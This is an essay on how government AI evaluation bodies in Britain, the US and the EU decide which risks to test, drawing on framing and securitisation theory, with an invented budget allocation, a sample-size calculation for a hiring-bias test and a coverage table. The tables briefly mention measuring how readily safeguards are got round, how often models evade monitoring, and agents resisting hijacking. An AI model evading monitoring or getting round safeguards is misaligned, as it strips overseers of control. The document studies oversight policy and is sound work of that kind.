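# How the mandates of government AI safety bodies decide what gets evaluated: one framing or many stakeholders

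## What are government AI evaluation bodies, and who decides what they look for?

Government AI evaluation bodies are public organisations that test advanced AI systems, or oversee the testing of them, so that governments need not rely on developers to learn what those systems can do. Britain and the United States set up theirs in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. None of them tests for everything that could go wrong. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute that would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, which he said included humanity losing control of AI (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Sixteen months later a different government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (UK government, *Tackling AI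 security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). The institute had the same chair on both dates, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Ministers had changed the institute's stated purpose without claiming that tests had found little bias.

Sunak wanted such a body because the only people then testing AI for safety were the companies that built it, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He also believed that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. But he ruled out a rush to regulate, because he thought nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. The institute would produce knowledge first and leave rules for later, so it began with no power to compel anybody.

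### What the bodies do

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software or give correct instructions for the steps in making a chemical weapon that a beginner would get wrong. A safeguard test measures how well the developer's protections, such as training the model to refuse and adding filters around it, block requests for that kind of help. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Pre-deployment access means that the developer lets testers do this work before the public can use the model, while there is still time to fix the problems they find.

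Evaluators can use these methods to test for problems unrelated to weapons or hacking. For example, a team with the same access could send a model a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure how its ratings change. Whether the team does this depends on its instructions and funding.

The British, American and European bodies have very different resources. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute itself and from AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the American figures come from the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

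| Body | Founded | Parent | Powers | Latest known budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (AI Safety Institute until February 2025, AI Security Institute since) | 2023 | Cabinet Office since July 2026; previously the science and technology department | No regulatory powers; voluntary access to models | £66m a year, with an additional £120m in the October 2026 Budget; more than 100 technical staff |
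| The US centre (AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025, then CAISSI from autumn 2026) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | No regulatory powers; voluntary access to models | $10m a year, or about $15m in 2026 with a loan; less than a third of the British staff |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers | More than 125 staff in 2025 |

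The Associated Press puts the British body's budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The two estimates are roughly consistent, given that Transformer counts half of a two-year, $10m loan as American funding for 2026.

The European office differs in its powers, which come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and classes the AI Act as comprehensive regulation and the UK AISI as pre-deployment evaluation. It uses a three-part test of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, under which somebody must be able to see what the governed party does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. The British and American bodies meet the first condition in part, as far as developers let them, but have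 no power of their own to impose consequences.

### The parts of a mandate

A body's mandate includes its founding document, ministers' statements, its budget, its reporting line and its powers, such as the agreements that give testers access to models. The body's name is what people see first. Its scope, the set of risks it actually tests for, can be narrower or wider than the mandate suggests.

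Of the things that determine what these bodies evaluate, the name has the least effect. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the federal statutory definition of AI, as TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The center's six duties listed in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, from June 2025, match the six in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and a few words differ about which NIST staff help with standards. In Britain the technology secretary,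 Peter Kyle, said when he renamed the institute that its work "won't change", and he told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. If he was right, Sunak's promise about bias had never described the institute's scope very well, and the new name changed little about what its testers did.

Founding documents constrain these bodies more, though how much depends on who can change them. The British institute is based on ministers' decisions rather than statute, so a minister could remove bias from the risks it studies with a speech and a press release. Its official mission would not have prevented this. On its government page, the AI Security Institute says it aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but it does not specify which risks. The American centre's duties are not in statute either. Roll Call's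 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. The EU's AI Office works under legislation that the Commission cannot rewrite alone.

A body's budget limits how many risks it can examine, whatever its documents allow. The American centre's budget must also cover work other than testing for dangerous capabilities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. Transformer reports that a draft bill would have authorised $100m for the centre, but a House rule limits the measure now before Congress to $20m. Governments can also name particular risks when they announce new funding. When the British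 government announced the additional £120m in October 2026, it cited resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to AFP.

Some evidence suggests that a body's resources affect what it finds. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This comparison is suggestive at best, because developers write those documents and the American centre may have found things that nobody published. Still, the two bodies had similar official lists of dangers to look for, and much of the difference between them was in money and staff.

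An evaluation body's reporting line determines who sees its findings first and who can withhold them. In July 2026 the British government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The testers now share a department with officials whose job is to spread the technology. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others think that closeness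 to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, each of which would bring its own idea of what counts as a danger, because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety.

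Access agreements may be the tightest limit on what a body evaluates, because it cannot test a model it cannot reach. Open-weight models are a large exception, since anybody can download and run them without permission. The American centre could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, for this reason, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They build on earlier agreements that the parties renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. A change of political direction therefore affected the terms on which the centre gets access to models.

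Compulsory access would give the government more power to evaluate models without necessarily widening what it evaluates. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and disclaims any mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That list does not include societal harms such as discrimination, misinformation, unhealthy dependence on chatbots and job loss.

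Ministers, presidents and legislatures hold most of the power over what government AI evaluation bodies look for, and the companies being tested control much of the access to their systems. Outside researchers and the people affected by AI systems have no direct control, so their influence depends on whether someone with that power listens to them.

### How a description of risk selects the tests

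The people who write a mandate have to describe a problem, and how they describe it partly determines what gets evaluated. The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of this process, called framing, in a 1993 article in the *Journal of Communication*. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a view of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four, and people can frame a matter without stating anything false.

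In his 2023 speech, Sunak warned that criminals could exploit AI for disinformation, fraud and cyber-attacks. Elsewhere in the speech he placed misinformation with bias among the "social harms". A false story about an election could fall under either heading. If it is treated as criminal misuse, the cause is an attacker, and the natural remedy is to find out whether a model helps attackers and to block them. But a social harm may involve no attacker. A product may give millions of people wrong answers, and the remedy then looks more like consumer protection. A body whose mandate covers only criminal misuse could test how readily a model writes propaganda on request and never measure how often it misleads an ordinary user.

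A mandate that defines risk from one such point of view is a single-framing mandate, and national security is now the usual framing. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle both defined the problem and made what Entman's scheme calls the moral judgement. He said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it was not for them to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This argument has some force, since people disagree about what fairness requires. But it is not clear why choosing which weapons, crimes and adversaries deserve public money should be any less political.

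The security framing covers more than war and espionage. The British institute's 2025 remit included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which harm individuals, because criminals commit them. The framing is less suited to harms that have no perpetrator. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties organisation in New York, made a related complaint about Washington to the Associated Press. He said that by treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, the administration overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

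### Breadth of input and breadth of scope

Complaints of this kind often lead to calls for multi-stakeholder input, which means giving groups such as developers, researchers, civil society, other regulators and affected people a formal role in deciding what gets evaluated. Such calls combine two questions that can have different answers: how many groups a government consults when it decides what to test, and how many kinds of risk it considers.

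| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Few groups heard** | The US centre since 2025: industry and security agencies; "demonstrable" risks to national security | UK AISI at its launch in 2023: a small expert board; everything from bias to loss of control |
| **Many groups heard** | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025): close to a thousand participants; four compulsory risks in its safety chapter | The Bletchley Park summit of 2023: governments, companies and civil society; social harms, misuse and loss of control |

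The American centre's cell follows from the duties listed on NIST's page. The centre is industry's main point of contact in government, coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and focuses its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park a week after his speech is in the diagonally opposite cell. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he reported that every country there, including China and the United States, had signed a statement on the nature of the risks. However, a summit does not run tests, and this one, despite its broad participation, did not commit any laboratory to a particular test.

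In the remaining two cells, wide consultation and wide scope do not go together. In the European case, a very large drafting exercise produced a short list of compulsory risks. The UK government consulted narrowly but set a wide scope. Its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the new institute the full range of risks and an advisory board of "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science".

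What a group is asked about also matters. In 2025 the British institute started a research project on AI behaviour and control with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon, Anthropic and civil society organisations (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). A partner in such a project can influence how researchers study the control of AI, but this gives it no say over whether the institute tests for discrimination.

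Britain's AI Security Institute has meanwhile moved from one column of the table to the other, at least as its ministers describe it. Its stated scope narrowed with no obvious change in who advises it. It still describes a board of national security and machine learning leaders, much like the board of 2023. It is therefore unclear how far the breadth of input determines the breadth of a body's scope, and what else does.

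## How does a mandate turn into a list of tests?

Consultation is only one influence on scope, because a mandate goes through several steps before anybody runs a test. Ministers state a purpose. Officials turn the purpose into a list of harms, and specialists work out how each harm could happen and what they could measure. Managers hire staff, find partners and negotiate access to models and data. Testers choose which tests to run in the time they have, somebody decides what to publish, and the results go to people who may not be able to act on them. A risk can drop out at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding it is unimportant.

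### From a purpose to a list of harms

The White House wrote much of the American centre's list. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions, according to a March 2026 NIST presentation. These include building and maintaining national security evaluations, and evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan also calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation, another concern about what models tell people, from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, along with references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion.

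By the time of the presentation, the centre was testing general skills, such as mathematics and software engineering, and dangerous capabilities in cyber-attack, chemistry and biology. It was also testing the performance of Chinese models and how well AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, resist hijacking. NIST's slides link all of this work to actions in the plan.

Developers keep their own lists, and a body that needs their consent may find it easiest to test for the risks they already track. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers typically monitor two to four kinds of risk, drawn from cyber-attack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and most do not explain why they leave others out. But OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. It should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible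 to remedy. Discrimination in hiring would probably fail these criteria, because employers discriminated before AI and the damage builds up over many small decisions.

Environmental agencies have narrowed their lists in similar ways. *Understanding Risk* (US National Research Council, 1996) traced the practice to narrow legal responsibilities, limited funds and political pressure, among other causes. Agencies usually justified a short list by assuming that hazards go together, so that a decision that protects people from the worst outcomes also protects them from the rest. The Council found this assumption less convincing as the outcomes of concern widened to include psychological, social and economic effects. It looks even weaker for AI, because a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't change how a model rates job applicants.

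Outsiders can sometimes change the list if officials hear them before the analysis begins. The Council gives the example of Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American industrial city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator when a plant to clean contaminated soil was proposed. The state planned to estimate the extra health risk from that one plant. Community representatives objected that the city already bore more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole. Even a flawless analysis by the state could have missed the residents' concern about their total exposure. Some harms are never considered at all, because nobody with influence regards them as safety issues.

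### From a harm to a number

"Biological misuse" and "discrimination" are too vague to test, so specialists write a scenario that describes who uses the model, what they ask for and how somebody gets hurt. Security specialists usually start with an attacker, such as a beginner who wants help growing a pathogen. An employment lawyer might start with a recruiter who asks the model to rank 300 applicants and means no harm. A team of only security specialists could have discrimination on its list and still never write the recruiter's scenario.

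The specialists also have to choose what to measure, and one scenario may allow several options. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, uses the example of a hiring tool. An evaluator might measure how many strong candidates the tool misses or how well it filters out unqualified ones, depending on what the business wants. Neither measure would show whether the tool treats equally good applicants alike.

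NIST has tried to make such choices explicit. In January 2026 the American centre released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer marks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, highlights its advice that evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether a benchmark measures that thing directly or only stands in for it. A biology exam, for instance, is at best a stand-in for the ability to help somebody make a weapon, because it doesn't test laboratory skill.

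This practice makes omissions easier to spot. If testers state that they are measuring whether a model helps attackers, readers are less likely to take a good result as reassurance about discrimination. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* identifies technical staff as the draft's primary audience, and they rarely choose which risks their employer addresses. The network's guide, which builds on the draft, recommends that evaluators acknowledge "any excluded aspects" of what they measure. A tester could follow that advice fully in a report on cyber-attacks without mentioning discrimination.

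Convenience also affects what evaluators choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". A computer can check whether a model broke into a test server, but it will struggle to judge whether a lonely user relies too much on a chatbot. The network's guide deals mainly with capabilities and leaves aside propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave, though the network may cover them later. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists discriminatory bias among the propensities in the EU's code of practice. Evaluators who train with the guide will therefore learn to test for other things before they learn to test for bias.

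A dispute over air pollution in Louisiana shows how much can depend on the period over which pollution is measured. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes residents near refineries who suspected that emissions were making them ill. To describe air quality broadly, regulators took 24-hour samples every sixth day and compared them with limits for eight-hour or annual averages. The residents used cheap devices called buckets to collect air for a few minutes, often while a plant was burning off gas or after an accident. In 2001 activists reported benzene near one refinery at 29 times the legal limit. State experts rejected such comparisons because the limit applied to an average. That objection was fair, but a programme built on averages could not show whether short peaks harm people. Even when Shell began monitoring the air in one of these communities in 2002, it looked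 at long-term averages.

### Staff, partners and access

Once a body has chosen what to measure, it needs people who can measure it. The American centre chairs a taskforce on AI and national security whose other members are the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies know about weapons, hacking and disease, and some hold secret information that no university could obtain. None of them focuses mainly on employment discrimination or consumer protection. The centre's outside partners include RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities, and more than 290 organisations belong to its consortium. The centre exchanges benchmarks and data with its partners, which gives them some influence over methods but no vote on which harms to test for.

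Managers also negotiate access, and the terms suit some tests better than others. The centre's agreements with developers waive the usual terms of service, giving security testers the permission they need to try to break a model's safeguards. But researchers studying unhealthy dependence need the developer's records of how the same people use a chatbot over months. Testing before release cannot replace those records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

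The last steps determine who learns of a result. Testers report to managers, who may share a finding with the developer, pass it to other agencies or publish it. The American centre's agreements allow it to give developers results in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards, and its taskforce distributes findings to the national security agencies. Developers and these agencies can both act on a finding that a model helps with cyber-attacks. A finding that a model gives some job applicants lower scores would be most useful to an employment regulator or to employers, who are not among these recipients. An official who plans next year's tests has little reason to commission one whose results the usual recipients won't use.

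### Why tested risks attract more tests

Suppose that building a new test takes ten weeks and running it on another model takes one. A field with five finished tests yields five findings in five weeks, while a field with none needs eleven weeks to yield its first. A manager who must show results soon will fund the established field, which can then hire more specialists, who build a sixth test. The network's guide slightly reinforces this process by advising evaluators to start by surveying existing benchmarks and to consider whether others have already reported results on them. The advice is sensible because such results help with validation. Economists who model how people divide effort among several tasks predict something similar.

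Of the 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 170 test for risks that researchers had already defined, with triggers fixed in advance. Some of these test for bias by swapping demographic details in a template, so a shortage of ready-made tests cannot explain why a security body leaves out bias. Such a shortage may help to explain why nobody measures dependence on chatbots.

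The Louisiana dispute is one of four cases that Frickel and colleagues use to explain "undone science", research that civil society groups consider valuable but that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They argue that because research is expensive and elites set the agenda for public and private funders, what gets studied tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They call this only a tendency, because elites disagree among themselves, funders differ, and some studies need no outside money.

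Another of their cases suggests that a body's method can prevent it from answering some questions. American and Canadian regulators restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, after detailed evidence that each one was harmful. Greenpeace and a joint advisory commission of the two governments wanted to treat them as a class. Counting by-products and breakdown products, there might be hundreds of thousands of these chemicals, too many for any agency to test individually. AI evaluation bodies also work product by product. Job losses depend on what thousands of employers do with many models, so no test of a single model can measure them.

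This research is limited evidence about AI. Frickel and colleagues rely mostly on interviews and fieldwork, largely in health and environmental science, and they leave open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They also start from questions that campaigners wanted answered, so we cannot infer from their cases how often an unfunded study would have been worth the money.

*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling 2012) is more concerned with what officials do with an assessment. Stirling argues that an assessment "closes down" a decision when it reduces disputed values and poorly understood dangers to a single verdict, and opens it up when it sets out the alternatives and what each would imply. He also wants regulators to "broaden out" their assessments to more issues, methods and perspectives. He notes that people outside formal risk assessment were the first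 to notice ozone depletion, the group of brain diseases that includes BSE, and chemicals that disrupt hormones. These are strong examples, but Stirling does not count the outside warnings that proved false, and a body with 100 weeks of testing time cannot follow up every warning. It can, however, open up decisions with little extra work if, instead of calling a model safe, it reports which risks it tested and which it did not, and leaves others to decide whether the gaps matter.

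### One model under two mandates

In an invented example, a government body has ten testers and ten weeks before a developer releases a model, so it has 100 tester-weeks. Its managers draw up one plan for a security mandate and another for a mandate that also covers societal harms.

| Type of risk | Weeks under the security mandate | Weeks under the wide mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 35 | 20 |
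| Help with chemical and biological weapons | 25 | 15 |
| Safeguards that attackers can get round | 20 | 15 |
| Loss of control | 15 | 10 |
| Fraud and child abuse images | 5 | 5 |
| Discrimination in hiring | 0 | 10 |
| Misleading answers to ordinary users | 0 | 10 |
| Unhealthy dependence on chatbots | 0 | 10 |
| Loss of work | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

The wide plan still gives 65 weeks to the risks on the security list. The other 35 weeks go to other risks, so testers have 15 fewer weeks for software flaws and 10 fewer for chemical and biological weapons. If they would have found a serious flaw in that time, the less thorough search leaves the public less safe.

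### What one missing test would cost

A manager with the security plan might say that the body cannot afford to test for discrimination. That worry is reasonable in general, and the National Academies also treated the cost of extending risk analysis to social outcomes as a legitimate concern. We can, though, work out what testing for discrimination in hiring would cost.

Suppose the testers split job applications of equal quality between names typical of two groups, and want to be able to detect a gap in shortlisting rates between 20% and 17%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one of this size. For two independent groups and a two-sided test, the number of applications in each group is:

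n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, z₁ is 1.960 (for the 5% level) and z₂ is 0.842 (for 80% power). With the numbers filled in:

n = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,626

So the testers need about 2,600 applications per group, or 5,200 in all. If each takes 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) and a million tokens cost $5, the model's answers cost about $52. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more applications, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap. Detecting a gap between 20% and 19% would take about 24,600 per group, which would cost less than $500 at the same prices. The testers could also save money by submitting each application twice, once under each name. If the verdict differed in one pair out of ten, about 870 pairs would be enough to detect the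 original three-point gap.

Staff time costs more than generating the model's answers, because staff have to write realistic applications, check that the applicants' names suggest the intended characteristics, and analyse the results. If that takes four weeks, the test uses 4% of the body's staff time, compared with 25% for chemical and biological weapons under the security plan. The mandate's framing therefore explains the test's absence better than a lack of resources does, because nobody working under the security mandate has a reason to ask for those four weeks.

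Another possible explanation is that testers doubt the result would carry over to real recruitment, where employers write their own instructions to the model and people review its choices. That objection is fair, but it also applies to a weapons test that ends before anyone enters a laboratory. The manager may also expect a university to run the comparison after release, since it needs no secret information or special access. This makes sense if a university does run it. For dependence on chatbots, however, time may well be the true explanation, since a study that follows users for six months cannot fit into a ten-week programme.

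### Reading a coverage table

At the end of the ten weeks an outsider could compile a coverage table from what the invented body has published under each plan.

| Type of risk | Published under the security mandate | Published under the wide mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Success rate on 60 tasks | Success rate on 35 tasks |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Hours needed to get round them | Hours needed to get round them |
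| Loss of control | Success rate at evading monitoring | Success rate at evading monitoring |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Refusal rate | Refusal rate |
| Discrimination in hiring | Nothing | Shortlisting rates of 20.1% and 19.8% |
| Misleading answers | Nothing | Error rate on everyday questions |
| Unhealthy dependence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of work | Nothing | Survey of employers' plans |

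Under the wide mandate, the body tested the risk of discrimination and found it small. With 2,600 applications per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.3 points runs from 1.9 points in one group's favour to 2.5 points in the other's, so a large gap in this task is unlikely. Under the security mandate, the body did not test for discrimination, and the true gap could be zero or ten points. A minister could truthfully say under either mandate that the body had "found no evidence of discrimination", but the statement would be informative only under the wide one.

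A weak test can mislead in a similar way. With 1,000 applications, 500 in each group, testers would detect a real gap between 20% and 17% only about 23% of the time. If they then reported "no significant difference", they would have filled the cell without learning much. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness. Rost notes that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

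Another limit of the table is that it covers only published work. The testers spent 25 weeks on chemical and biological weapons under one mandate and 15 under the other, but the government classified the results, so outsiders can't distinguish this heavily tested risk from one that nobody examined. The table would also omit anything that testers told the developer in confidence. Readers can therefore tell from it that a body published nothing on a subject, but not whether it did any work on it. The problem grows when a government stops publication altogether, as the American administration has done.

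Prandi and colleagues built a table of this kind for public benchmarks. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the EU's code, and checked the method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, which is a model's tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. Security risks, too, can therefore go untested when the people who write the tests have other interests. But the researchers chose these six benchmarks from public ones that developers use, plus one newer set, so the empty cells don't show what developers or governments test privately.

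Anyone who compiles such a table should record how they searched, what they could not find and the date they stopped. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) does this for national AI policies. Whoever compiles the table also has to choose its rows, and that choice is itself a framing. If the table above had only its first five rows, chemical and biological weapons would be the only visible gap under either mandate.

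## What makes a safety concern count as legitimate?

Somebody chooses which harms get a row in a coverage table, and many of the harms that people blame on AI never do. To get a row, a concern usually has to meet three conditions. Officials must recognise it as a kind of harm their body exists to deal with, it must rest on a kind of evidence they accept, and whoever raises it must have standing, meaning that officials think that person or group deserves a hearing on the subject. No mandate lists these conditions, but they help to explain why a concern that looks strong to outsiders can be left out.

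In February 2025, British ministers stopped recognizing bias as a concern for the government's AI safety body, although the evidence for it had not weakened. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* describes a growing body of research on biased and harmful outcomes in many uses of AI. It also reports that practitioners disagree about whether AI is risky in itself or only in particular applications. An official who takes the second view can accept that a hiring tool discriminates and still leave the problem to an employment regulator.

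Some legislators have rejected concerns about loss of control for lack of evidence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Nobody doubts that extinction would be a harm, and some of the field's best-known scientists had raised the alarm, so the objection was to the evidence. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the *Washington Post*, which called the risk "purely hypothetical".

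The paper on the UN compact also gives an example in which the people affected lack standing. It argues that neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in poorer countries, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. Misinformation is a familiar harm and Kenyans have direct experience of it, but they have no formal say in what a British or American body tests. This is partly justified, since a government body answers to its own voters, but it could still ask Kenyans what went wrong.

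The conditions also affect one another. An intelligence agency can ask officials to rely on evidence that nobody else may see, but the Louisiana residents could not get state experts to accept their air samples.

### Changing the words and changing the emphasis

Whether officials recognise a harm depends partly on how somebody describes it to them. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average, but 72% preferred the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so the certain option was now one in which 400 people would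 die. Only 22% preferred it. The psychologists saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise doesn't seem to give much protection.

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) calls this equivalency framing because the two versions are logically the same. He distinguishes it from emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others. For example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. This is emphasis framing because the two claims, though both may be true, are not logically equivalent.

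Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in American documents changed little beyond the wording, since the legal definition stayed the same. But Jason Blazakis's opinion article *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) argues that the new term draws the president into a dispute about whether the technology will end in utopia or disaster. Replacing "safety" with "security" shifts the emphasis to attackers and foreign adversaries.

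Emphasis framing is not necessarily deceptive. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, and a minister who hears a lot about biological weapons may be right to worry more about them. The danger is that the minister may not hear about other risks.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples suggests why a narrow mandate may win support easily. They cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when the researchers described it as effective in half of cases than when they described it as fully effective against one of two equally likely strains. Similarly, a buyer can see insurance against fire but not flood as complete protection against fire or as partial protection against losing a house. The same government programme could sound complete when described as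 "protecting the country from AI-enabled weapons" and half-finished when described as "testing for some of the ways AI hurts people". This is only an analogy, since the study was not about ministers or AI.

### What calling something a security threat does

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the founders of what political scientists call the Copenhagen School, set out their theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It holds that calling an issue a matter of "security" can change how it is handled. As Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory*, a political leader, agency or pressure group declares that an issue threatens the survival of something an audience values, such as the state. If the audience accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional measures, the issue leaves ordinary politics. It gains urgency, and those in charge can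 act with less public argument. The threat may be real, but the theory is about the effects of accepting the label. It also allows for attempts that fail because the audience isn't persuaded.

The issue also often moves to more closed settings. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that security establishments can classify information, restrict who takes part in a programme and control how others describe the threat. Critics without a security clearance then can't check whether the weapons tests were any good. The paper also predicts that security claims will succeed more easily for remote, abstract systems than for everyday ones, because people compare claims about the tools they use with their own experience. For example, a recruiter who uses a chatbot every day to rank applicants is unlikely to see it as a national security threat.

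Governments can treat AI as a security matter without making testing a priority. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what large AI companies told the American government as it prepared its AI Action Plan, and finds that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for instance, argued that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve national security. If a country's safety depends on leading in AI, any rule that slows its companies looks dangerous. Appeals to national security can therefore support both more testing of models for weapons risks and fewer obligations on the companies that build them.

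*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, argues that securitisation theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but gives limited insight into how institutions then act on it. Chinese officials treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and have responded with comprehensive regulation. A security framing can therefore produce a long list of risks or a short one.

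Campaigners might get discrimination tested by calling it a security threat too. Wæver warned against this kind of move in 1995, because adding one subject after another to "security" would eventually take in the whole political agenda. If the campaigners succeeded, discrimination might get priority, but what fairness requires might no longer be openly debated. The Copenhagen School generally prefers to return issues to normal politics, but that preference is hard to apply to a working recipe for a nerve agent, which should be kept secret.

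### Public image and the institution in charge

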